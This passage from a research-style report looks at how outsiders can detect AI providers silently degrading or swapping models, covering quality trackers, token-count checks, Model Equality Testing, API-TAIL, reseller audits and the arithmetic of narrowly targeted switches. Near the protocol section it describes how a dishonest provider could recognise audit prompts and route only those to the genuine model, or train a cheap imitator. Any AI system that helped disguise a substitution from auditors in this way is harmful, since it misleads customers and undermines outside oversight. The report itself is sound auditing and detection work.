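| One week | 350 | 13% |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 39% |
| 84 days | 4,200 | 80% |

Comparing two days detects the drop barely more often than it raises a false alarm. By the time the tracker has enough tasks, the company may have fixed the fault or replaced the model. All three of Anthropic's changes in spring 2026 lasted less than 84 days.

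A short fault has to be severe for such a tracker to detect it. In January 2026 a member of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault that had begun on the 26th and ended with a rollback on the 28th. In two days the tracker would run 100 tasks. Even if the normal success rate were known exactly, that would be enough to reliably detect only a drop of at least about 14 percentage points.

Running the same tasks in both periods makes a drop easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which takes only the tasks whose result changed and checks whether more went from pass to fail than from fail to pass. If 10% of the tasks change result, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the same three-point drop. On average, about 57 of them would go from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass.

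The saving depends on how consistent the model is. If 30% of the tasks change result, the test needs about 2,600 tasks. A coding agent that takes many steps can easily be that inconsistent. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to change result, because they add cost without helping detect a decline.

Defective tasks also make a tracker less sensitive. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken, some because their tests reject correct solutions. If 30% of a tracker's tasks were impossible to pass, a three-point drop on the other tasks would lower the overall score by only 2.1 points, and the tracker would need about twice as many tasks to detect it.

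A steady score on a small tracker is therefore weak evidence against a modest decline. A drop can also come from the tool around the model, as the Claude Code problems did. Distinguishing a changed tool from a different model requires another kind of test.

### How constant complaint hides a switch

In the invented example, complaints were useful evidence because they were more common when something was wrong. If loud complaints came in 90% of months whether or not there was a fault, they would leave the probability of a fault at 10%. Real victims would be posting every month, but nobody could distinguish them from the other people complaining.

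In March 2026, Anthropic found the early reports about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Outsiders have the same difficulty. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off than that the model had got worse. In August 2025 he reported a complaint that had a real cause, but said that such complaints often prove unfounded. In April 2026 he wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". Anyone who dismissed the later complaints because of the 2023 case would have been wrong both times.

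A narrow switch is especially hard to detect from complaints. Of the posts that Dai and colleagues analysed, 3.0% mentioned a recent drop in quality, or roughly four a day on average. By chance alone, the daily count could range from zero to eight, so a switch that prompted one extra post a day would not stand out.

Specific complaints also get mixed up with general ones. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases posts from some users who lament that ChatGPT has lost its depth or its soul, and from another who complains that it ignores the user's choice of model. The last complaint is about routing, and the user could check it, while the others are mostly about taste.

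During the argument over Claude Code, Reddit users similarly claimed that the tool was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected, and that users could see this only in the detailed log. InfoQ noted that Anthropic didn't address this in its postmortem. Handing parts of a job to a smaller model may be a sensible design, but a user who had picked Opus might well regard it as a substitution. This claim attracted far less attention than the theory that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude.

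### What each kind of complaint justifies

| What the person has | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A feeling that answers are worse | Noting the date, checking the settings and starting a log |
| Many people with the same feeling | Checking release notes and status pages, and running a test |
| One bad answer, saved in full | Repeating the prompt several times in new conversations |
| A prompt that used to work reliably and now fails reliably | Telling the provider that something changed, with dates and request identifiers |
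| Weeks of logs showing a change in measured behaviour | Asking the provider for a public explanation, while leaving the cause open |
| A significant drop on a large, fixed set of tasks | Saying that the product got worse on those tasks, then testing the same model through the API |
| A log naming a different model from the one selected | Saying that a substitution occurred in that response, and asking which rule or fault caused it |

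The last row doesn't depend on quality. The Codex subscriber who found gpt-5.2 in the log would have had a valid complaint even if the code had been excellent. Most of the other rows require a comparison, so it helps to save some prompts and answers while the product still seems to be working well.

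## Testing from outside whether the named model is answering

Saved answers can show that a product changed, but not which model wrote them. Several checks are meant to identify the model. The simplest is a single question, which proves very little. The strongest requires a few hundred requests and a copy of the model's weights, which the public doesn't have for Claude, Gemini or the GPT models in ChatGPT.

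### Asking the model its name

A model learns its name in training, but its training text also contains many other models' names. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer as their own. Because the right model often gives a wrong name, a wrong name is weak evidence that another model was substituted.

Some models identify themselves much more accurately than others. The four reasoning models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the right family name in all but six of 320 trials, though none gave its exact model name. In *STEMMA* (2026), Krishna and Jain hid the identity question inside stories, hypothetical situations and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82% across 16 models. For the Chinese model Kimi, it fell from 61% to 11% between versions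 K2.5 and K2.6, so an ordinary update can change how a model names itself.

The provider can also dictate how a model identifies itself. Cai and colleagues gave three models a system prompt saying that they were Llama, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Asking a model what it is may expose a careless switch to another company's model, but it can't reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from Opus 5.

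### The model field and the bill

The provider's software writes the model field in a response, so a mismatch there, as in the Codex log, is much stronger evidence of substitution than a match is evidence that the named model answered. A reseller can copy in whatever name the customer asked for, and a badly configured server may report the name in its settings instead of the model it loaded.

The number of tokens billed can be more revealing. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same message can produce different token counts on different models. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent three messages to an endpoint that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. The same messages come to 15, 40 and 21 tokens on Maverick, and to exactly 20, 43 and 24 on Google's Gemma 4 31B.

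Text added before the customer's message also raises the token count. A one-line question about the date used 12 tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Grok's surplus was the same for every message, which points to a long hidden prefix. But such text doesn't always appear on the bill. Five models gave the correct date although Parikh hadn't supplied it, and the bill included no tokens for it.

Billed token counts work well for detecting a swap between model families, but they are nearly useless when a provider substitutes an older model from the same family, because models from one developer often share a tokenizer. Two releases of Mistral Small, for example, produced identical counts. A provider that knew about the check could also bill the expected number of tokens.

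### Speed, style and test scores

Response speed can't identify a model because it varies for many ordinary reasons, and writing style is only slightly better evidence. Parikh found an endpoint for Kimi K2.5 that answered without reasoning, in a median of three tokens, while other companies' endpoints for the same model reasoned every time. Its answers resembled those of the older Kimi K2. But when Parikh turned reasoning off at the other endpoints, three of them also gave answers like K2's. The first endpoint may well have been serving Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off.

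Test scores can falsely suggest that a model was substituted or fail to reveal that it was. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) bought access to well-known models through three unofficial resellers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Yet a separate identification test matched all three resellers' endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outsiders don't know what caused the drop, but the resellers' scores were so close together that they may share a supplier or setting.

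At one reseller, answers sold as GPT-4o-mini's looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The genuine models score 44.6% and 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, so a customer who checked with that test probably wouldn't have noticed a difference. Competition mathematics separates them better, with scores of 14.4% and 3.3%.

### Why honest endpoints give different answers

A statistical test compares many answers from the endpoint with what the claimed model would produce. Even the claimed model rarely repeats an answer word for word, so the tester has to compare how often different kinds of answer appear.

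Testing from outside is harder because honest providers run the same weights in different ways. They choose the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Some also penalise words that have already appeared or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. According to *API-TAIL*, even the developer of one of the models it tested applies a repetition penalty on its own endpoint.

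The tester has to check whether the answers fit any legitimate way of running the claimed model, which statisticians call testing a composite null hypothesis. A test that allows for only one way of running the model will wrongly flag honest providers that use another. Allowing for every legitimate way avoids this, but small substitutions can then go undetected because their effects fall within the permitted differences.

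### Two earlier tests

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing in 2024. As Cai and colleagues explain it, the tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test combines three averages of this count, k:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{endpoint}} + \overline{k}_{\text{copy}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between}}$$

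Suppose two answers from the endpoint match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the copy, but an endpoint answer and a copy answer match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the tester treats the difference as statistically significant.

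The original study found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced a different distribution of answers than Meta's own weights did. A quantized version or a changed setting could have the same effect as a swapped model, so the result doesn't show that 11 providers had swapped the model. The test can also miss quantization. When Cai and colleagues tried it on quantized versions of smaller models, its statistical power stayed below 20%.

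*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester runs the claimed model locally, generates perhaps 100 answers to each prompt, and scores every answer, including the endpoint's, by how far down the local model's ranking of likely next tokens its tokens fall. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.30.

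With the right model, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 200 prompts, about 20 should fall in each tenth of the range, whereas a substitute might put 50 in the top tenth. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - e_k\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_k = \frac{k - 0.5}{n}$$

Here n is the number of prompts, rₖ is the k-th smallest rank, and eₖ is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even.

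Zhu and colleagues built their rank test around ordinary-looking prompts so that a provider could not easily recognise the audit. In their experiments it had more statistical power than Model Equality Testing. But both tests assume that the tester knows how an honest provider runs the model. Parikh cites a 2026 study, AgentProv, in which honest providers added a system prompt. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected 67% of them, and the rank test 53%.

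### Counting improbable answers

*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm published in October 2026, is meant to distinguish a setting that affects every answer from a substitute model that writes only some of them. The tester runs the claimed model on each returned answer to measure the surprisal of each token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal.

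Some sentences are naturally less predictable than others. The test therefore subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect at each position and divides by the normal amount of variation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t - H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

In this formula s is the actual surprisal of the token at position t, H is the expected surprisal there, and σ² is its variance. A typical answer scores near 0. Next the tester recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero:

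$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_r z_r(T)\right|$$

This step, called temperature alignment, corrects for much of the effect of an honest provider's settings. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3.

An invented example shows why alignment matters. Every answer has 20 positions, and at each one the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%. A typical answer uses the unlikely word twice and scores 0, while an answer that uses it seven times scores 3.7. A tester collects 200 answers from each of three endpoints. At the third, a cheaper model wrote 20 of the 200 and used the unlikely word ten times in each.

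| Invented endpoint | Fitted temperature | Answers above 3 without alignment | Answers above 3 with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model at temperature 1 | 1.00 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Right model at temperature 1.5 | 1.50 | 13 | 1 |
| Right model at temperature 1, plus 20 substituted answers | 1.21 | 20 | 20 |

If the tester flags any endpoint with more than seven such answers, then with alignment the second endpoint passes and the third is still flagged. In practice, the researchers set the limit by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits stayed within, and they used the largest of these counts. The limits ranged from five to eight.

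Researchers tried the test on 26 ordinary honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma 4 31B, with 200 requests per audit. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 at any endpoint. To measure power, the probability that the test detects a substitution, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents.

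The other three settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. With short answers, the power was 0.33 when a company other than the developer hosted the substitute and 0.42 when the answers came from the developer's platform. With long answers from the developer's platform, it was 0.00. Doubling the number of requests didn't help, and substituting a quarter of the answers raised the power to only 0.07. With long answers from the same release hosted by the other company, the power was 0.69, so how a substitute is run can evidently determine whether the test detects it.

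The researchers also adapted the two earlier tests to the same conditions: 200 requests, short answers, 10% substitution and a limit that covered every legitimate configuration. Both had a power of 0.00. They reason that a limit high enough to cover every legitimate configuration also tolerates a small substitution. Results from their own method support this, since its power fell to zero in three of the four groups of tests when they removed the alignment step. The earlier tests do better on easier problems. When Zhang and colleagues swapped models completely on endpoints they controlled, Model Equality Testing missed about 19% of the swaps and wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest cases.

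Even with alignment, some honest providers will fail an audit, so a failure does not by itself show that another model answered. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Two Gemma endpoints that stored the weights in a 4-bit format and ignored the requested temperature failed about a third of the long-answer audits.

### Testing a reseller against the official service

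Nobody outside Anthropic can run Claude's weights, but a customer can put the same questions to Claude through Anthropic and to a reseller, then compare the answers. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The model keeps giving the same answer to these questions, right or wrong, and other models often give a different one. GPT-5.4, for example, answers that the industrial chemical hexamethyldisilazane boils at 126 °C. Easier questions, such as the boiling point of water, are less useful because most models answer them correctly, and very obscure questions get a different guess each time.

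The tester first uses the official endpoint to generate hundreds of such questions, asks them again under different settings, and keeps those with stable answers. Another round measures how often the official endpoint's own answers disagree. The tester then takes the highest disagreement rate compatible with that data at 99% confidence and flags a reseller whose answers disagree significantly more often.

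If the original model disagrees with itself on six of 300 questions, its measured self-disagreement rate is 2%, and the pessimistic estimate is about 4.8%. The test would then flag a reseller with 22 or more mismatches. Fang and colleagues' comparison of four models suggests that most substitutes would have well over 22, since other models gave the original's answer to such questions only 44% to 79% of the time.

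In trials with 16 models, the test caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of an endpoint against itself, or in 28 later ones. It also raised none in 30 trials with different system prompts and temperatures, whereas Model Equality Testing raised 29. The test could still distinguish 15 other models from Claude Opus 4.6 when they were told that they were that model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

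The test is much weaker when only some requests go to a substitute model. With two rounds of questions, it reached 95% power only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the two models. It also flagged none of nine endpoints serving quantized versions, so an auditor can use it to look for a different model without quantization causing false alarms, but can't use it to detect quantization.

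The official endpoint can change too. After about six months, 10 of 11 retested endpoints still matched their original answers, but GLM-5's self-disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor using old reference answers could have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller of swapping models, so the official endpoint needs to be rechecked on the same day as the reseller.

The method can't detect substitution on a developer's own endpoint, because the substitute's answers would become the reference. It can still compare a developer's products with one another. Fang and colleagues put their questions to Claude Code and Codex and found that the answers matched those from the same models' APIs. A similar comparison might have revealed Codex's switch to GPT-5.2, if the API was still serving the newer model.

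### What audits of resellers found

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers, including 116 accepted by conferences or journals. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services. Some of the papers may describe a different model from the one they name.

The audits produced very different rates:

| Audit | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
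|---|---|---|
| Original Model Equality Testing study | 31 for Llama models | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 at three unofficial resellers | 11 |
| Fang and colleagues | 42 at eleven resellers | 12 |
| Parikh | 96 for open models on OpenRouter | 4 |

These four estimates measure different things. OpenRouter is a marketplace that discloses which company handles a request, and Parikh tested open models that anyone may host. The unofficial resellers sell mainly closed models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them, so they have more to gain from swapping models, and their customers can hardly complain to the developer.

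The tests also differ in reliability. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, which asks a few fixed questions and picks the most similar model from a list. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases on their own controlled endpoints. But in tests by Fang and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 models, and 19 of 30 cases once they varied the settings. Four of the 11 flagged endpoints in the reseller study also matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would be unlikely to save the reseller money. Some of the 11 are probably real substitutions, but the proportion is uncertain.

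Ten of the 12 flags in Fang and colleagues' survey concerned Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models tested. Seven resellers sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive one at one. This pattern fits deliberate substitution well, though the researchers caution that a flag alone doesn't reveal the cause.

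The clearest case is the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint that returned Gemma's token counts. Parikh's test collects one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and compares them with profiles of 94 models. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. The endpoint's answers matched Gemma 4, while Maverick ranked 91st, and the endpoint identified itself as Gemma in two of three replies. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick, sent without choosing a host, returned Gemma's token counts.

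When Parikh reported the finding on 14 October 2026, the provider didn't address the counts but replied that it was serving Meta's official release. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day, and by 20 October the endpoint was no longer listed. The evidence that Gemma was answering is very strong. It is not known whether someone chose to serve Gemma or loaded the wrong weights by mistake.

Parikh flagged three other endpoints. The Kimi endpoint probably had reasoning turned off, and the other two cases are unresolved. One of those two endpoints belongs to Mistral, the model's developer. Mistral may be serving a newer release under an older name, or a fixed 12-token prefix may be altering the answers.

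### Watching one endpoint for changes

A customer with neither the weights nor a trusted endpoint can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for very short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero a model should always output the more likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences make it alternate between them. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

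To find these prompts, the tester sends each candidate three times and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers then recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and took three new answers to each at every later check. If nothing has changed and each tie is even, a prompt gives the same answer three times in a row with a probability of 1/4. All five do so with a probability of

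$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.001$$

This becomes the likely result after a small change to the model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each of the inexpensive endpoints in the study.

A 23-day study of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its changelog, which said that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had been redirected to Ministral-3-14B, a different model, on 29 January. Public records didn't directly confirm the other seven. The method needs a usable prompt for each endpoint, and a larger search found one for only 78% of 131 endpoints.

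A detected change could be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware. Comparing new answers with recorded ones also can't show whether the first model was the one named. If the provider was already substituting another model when the customer recorded the original answers, a steady result means only that the substitution has continued.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What the tester needs | Use against a reseller | Use against the developer's own service |
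|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from a trusted copy | Yes | Only if the weights are public |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights | Open models only | Only if the weights are public |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights | Open models only | Only if the weights are public |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | A trusted official endpoint | Yes | Only to compare its products with one another |
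| One-word answers | Profiles of the candidate models | Yes | Only if the profiles came from another trusted host |
| Change detection | Earlier answers from the same endpoint | Changes only | Changes only |

The last column matters most to people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly. None of these tests can establish that the developer's own API is serving the named snapshot. A customer can show that the service has changed since launch or that the app and the API behave differently, but establishing more than that requires evidence from inside the company.

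### A protocol

Someone who expects to publish an accusation, or to rely on a clean result, should settle most of the decisions before seeing any answers.

1. Write down the exact claim, including the model name, the route, the dates and the settings. Decide whether quantization or an added system prompt would count as a breach.
2. Choose the prompts, the number of requests, the flagging limit and the smallest substitution worth detecting. Keep some prompts private for a second round.
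3. Rehearse on an endpoint known to be honest, then mix in answers from a likely substitute. This gives a false-alarm rate and a power for the actual prompts and settings.
4. Spread the requests over several accounts, days and new conversations, and save the model field and the token count with each answer. Analyse each account separately as well as together, because a switch on one account can vanish in the average.
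5. Adjust for the number of endpoints. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an audit of 20 honest endpoints has a 64% chance of flagging at least one.
6. Repeat any positive result with the private prompts. This guards against bad luck but not against an honest provider with unusual settings, which may fail every time.
7. Look for a different kind of evidence, such as token counts, and try to remove innocent explanations. Parikh did this by supplying a system prompt and by turning reasoning off.
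8. Send the provider the data before publishing, and report its answer.

A negative result should be reported with the test's power. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an endpoint gives one answer in ten from the previous Qwen release, and the endpoint then passes a 200-request audit. If the audit's power is 0.69, that chance falls to about 3%. It falls to about 7% if the power is 0.33, and stays at 10% if the power is 0.00. A pass also doesn't rule out substitutes the tester never tried, lower rates of switching, or switching at later dates.

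A provider might also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could match incoming prompts against known benchmarks and send only the matches to the genuine model. Parikh acknowledges that a provider could do the same with the published one-word questions, or train a cheap model to imitate the answers. The one-token prompts used for change detection look even less like ordinary customer prompts. Fang and colleagues' questions are harder to filter out because an auditor can generate new ones and reword them.

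A better defence for open models would be to apply the typicality test to answers logged during normal work. The provider can't have given those requests special treatment as a test, because nobody had yet decided to run one. The test needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt, but the logs must contain the full prompts. The customer should pick the period to test before looking at the scores.

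## Judging whether a narrowly aimed switch would be noticed

An audit can catch a switch only if the auditor's requests trigger it. In the paragraph that Willison preserved, Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who sent 200 randomly chosen requests would have had about a 6% chance of getting at least one weakened answer.

Whether the people who use the product every day would notice a switch depends on who is looking, what evidence they can get, how long they have and what counts as noticing. A programmer who complains that Codex is slow today has noticed something, but not necessarily a switch. A stricter standard is that, within a few weeks, someone outside the company has evidence that would convince a stranger that the product treats certain topics or accounts differently. Thousands of people can feel that their answers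 have got worse without any of them having such evidence.

### Telling two answers apart

Even specialists find it hard to recognise a model from its writing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers trying to tell two models apart by eye were right only 60% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their text classifier picked the correct model out of five 97% of the time. At 65% accuracy, a person would need to judge about 29 answers from the same model to have a 95% chance that most of their guesses were right.

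After the backlash of August 2025, two blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 measured which model people preferred, not whether they could identify it. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on subjects such as venting and life advice. Each evaluator wrote a prompt, saw an answer from each model under a random label and rated both. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

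In their detailed ratings, the evaluators marked GPT-4o as having a problem with flattery in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. Flattery can therefore help someone recognize GPT-4o, but it was missing from most of GPT-4o's answers.

VentureBeat described the other comparison, a public website by an anonymous developer. A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but they were hardly a random sample. The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". That remark is informal evidence, but it bears more directly on recognition than the votes do.

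Users can also prefer answers produced with less reasoning. Scale AI, which ranks models by users' votes, found that people consistently ranked GPT-5 higher at low reasoning effort than at medium, and higher at medium than at high. Users might therefore like a product more after its provider quietly reduced its reasoning effort.

### Noticing a change in one's own use

In ordinary use, people see only one answer at a time. The closest experiment to this situation tested facial recognition rather than a chatbot. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people each do eight searches for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. The software randomly picked an older or a newer model for each search. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed.

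Participants were right 48.9% of the time about whether the model had changed. They reported a change in 57.0% of cases when it had changed and 61.6% when it hadn't, so their reports were no evidence of a change. This is striking because the screen showed the number of possible matches for both searches, and the older model returned 378 on average while the newer one returned 20.

Yet the same people rated the newer model as more accurate (33.6 against 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100), so they felt the difference in quality without recognising its cause.

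The experiment probably understates how well a regular user could notice a switch. The participants were new to the tool, nearly every search used a different photograph, and being asked a question after each search encourages guessing. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification site who knew about the new model and could switch between it and the old one. These users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. But one user saw little difference, and some thought the old model was slower although the retrieval times were identical.

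A model's name affects how people judge it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, after showing them a page that described that model, a stronger one or a weaker one. In the most extreme cases, people used GPT-3.5 under the name GPT-5, or GPT-5 under the name GPT-3.5. Before starting, people shown a stronger model's description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those shown a weaker model's description rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed.

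The quality of participants' work depended on the model they actually used, not on how it was described. But their performance didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Someone who gets a weaker model under a familiar name may therefore still judge it partly by the name's reputation. The study lasted one session and didn't measure whether anyone suspected a swap. A subscriber who has used the original model for months has a better basis for comparison than the participants did.

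A switch in the middle of a conversation can be even less conspicuous. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested nine models by having one write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last turn. They compared each final model's performance with how it did when it had written the whole conversation. On a test of following accumulated instructions, continuing another model's conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points.

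A user would care more about how the replacement compares with the model that started the conversation. The study's full results allow that comparison for questions about a passage of text. When GPT-5.2 began the conversation, the last answer scored 0.750 out of 1 if GPT-5.2 wrote it, 0.760 if GPT-5 mini did, and 0.700 if the even smaller GPT-5 nano did. The margins of error overlap, even with 200 conversations and an answer key. Harder questions might show a clearer difference between the models.

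The replacement may also pick up its predecessor's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a larger Qwen model took over work begun by a much smaller one, and the larger model's signs of checking its own work fell almost to the smaller model's level. The effect was weaker in web searches. Neither this experiment nor the previous one asked people whether they noticed, so little is known about how often people would notice a chatbot changing models mid-conversation.

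### Changes of manner and changes of substance

Users can spot a refusal in a single answer, and a warm chatbot turning formal can be nearly as obvious. People complained about this change in tone when ChatGPT moved their emotional messages off GPT-4o. But users can still be wrong about what changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined users' claims that GPT-4o's successors were cold and soulless, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

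A subtle change in content is much harder to notice. The pharmacist's summary of plant poisons could read as smoothly as ever but leave out one important interaction. The pharmacist might catch the omission, but a student learning the subject from the same summary would have no reason to look for it.

An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) supports this distinction. An assistant responded to people's decisions in one of six ways, which included complying, challenging the decision, and quietly producing something other than what the person had asked for. People then rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision. The quiet substitution scored 2.57 on average, almost the same as the 2.52 for plain compliance, while the four more open responses scored between 4.02 and 5.00. Participants' confidence in their decisions did not differ detectably either.

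Similarly, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found no statistically significant difference in people's preferences between ordinary chatbot answers and answers with advertisements worked into them. This suggests that changing the content of answers doesn't necessarily make people dissatisfied, though it doesn't prove that nobody noticed the advertisements.

Expertise helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people whether news texts came from a person or a machine, a different task from spotting a weakened answer. As a group, they couldn't tell. Accuracy rose with self-reported expertise (correlation 0.35) and fell after about 30 texts as people tired. An expert who checks every answer for signs of weakening will also tire.

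### The arithmetic of a small target

If a switch affects 0.03% of requests at random, the number n needed for a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer is

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 0.0003)} \approx 10{,}000$$

A sample can include an affected request without anyone recognising it. Suppose the switch affects 0.03% of requests and cuts their success rate by 50 percentage points. The overall average then falls by 0.0003 × 50, or 0.015 points, which no practical quality tracker could detect.

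A narrowly aimed switch is much easier to detect when the test prompts are on the affected topic. The table is based on a normal success rate of 80% that falls to 30% on affected requests. The last column gives the approximate number of answers needed from each of two services, the suspect one and an unaffected one, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Share of the tester's prompts affected | Prompts for a 95% chance of including one | Fall in the average, in points | Answers needed from each service |
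|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 0.015 | 112 million |
| 1% | 299 | 0.5 | 101,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 5 | 1,090 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 50 | 12 |

A tester who guesses the topic exactly could finish in an afternoon. A tester who is only roughly right, so that one prompt in ten triggers the switch, needs about 90 times as many answers. For a tester who never suspects the topic, the figures in the top row still apply.

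A safeguard that affects a small share of all traffic can still affect a large share of some organisations' requests. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests, and nine requests would have been enough for a 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. If they were heavy users who sent 2% of all traffic, it would have affected 1.5% of their requests, and they would have needed about 200 requests for the same chance.

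When a switch is tied to accounts, extra requests from an unaffected account don't help, so the chance of detecting it depends on how many accounts are tested. If the switch applies to one account in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including an affected one. It is much better to start with people who already suspect their own accounts are affected.

### Why somebody might notice

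Popular products have so many users that even a tiny share is a crowd. On an invented service with 100 million requests a day, 0.03% is 30,000 answers. Most of the people who receive them will shrug, but a single person with a good record can be enough. If each affected person has a one in 1,000 chance of proving the switch within a month, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

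This comes to 95% for 3,000 people.

Regular users also know the product better than participants in an experiment do. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* paraphrases a post about GPT-5.1 Thinking returning nonsense in ten seconds on tasks that normally took a minute. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the Hacker News discussion of the Codex switch, a verified user whose requests were again going to the older model wrote that the "difference is apparent". Nobody tested that user blind, but the original poster had started with a vague feeling and within a day had a log that showed the wrong model.

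Once one person has evidence of a switch, others know what to look for. The Decoder reports that after a user documented ChatGPT's safety routing, others confirmed similar results. Specialists can also test the output itself. An engineer who runs generated training code finds out how fast it is, regardless of how the accompanying text sounds.

A deliberate switch also involves several people at the company. One person writes the rule, another deploys it, and others handle the complaints. Any of them might tell a journalist or insist that the company mention the practice in a document.

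### Why nobody might

The same formula gives much lower chances for small groups. With 300 affected people, the chance of proof within a month falls to 26%, and with 30 people to 3%. The formula also assumes that each person's chance of proving the switch is independent of everyone else's. If users have no record that distinguishes a switched answer from a normal one, 3,000 people may all fail for the same reason.

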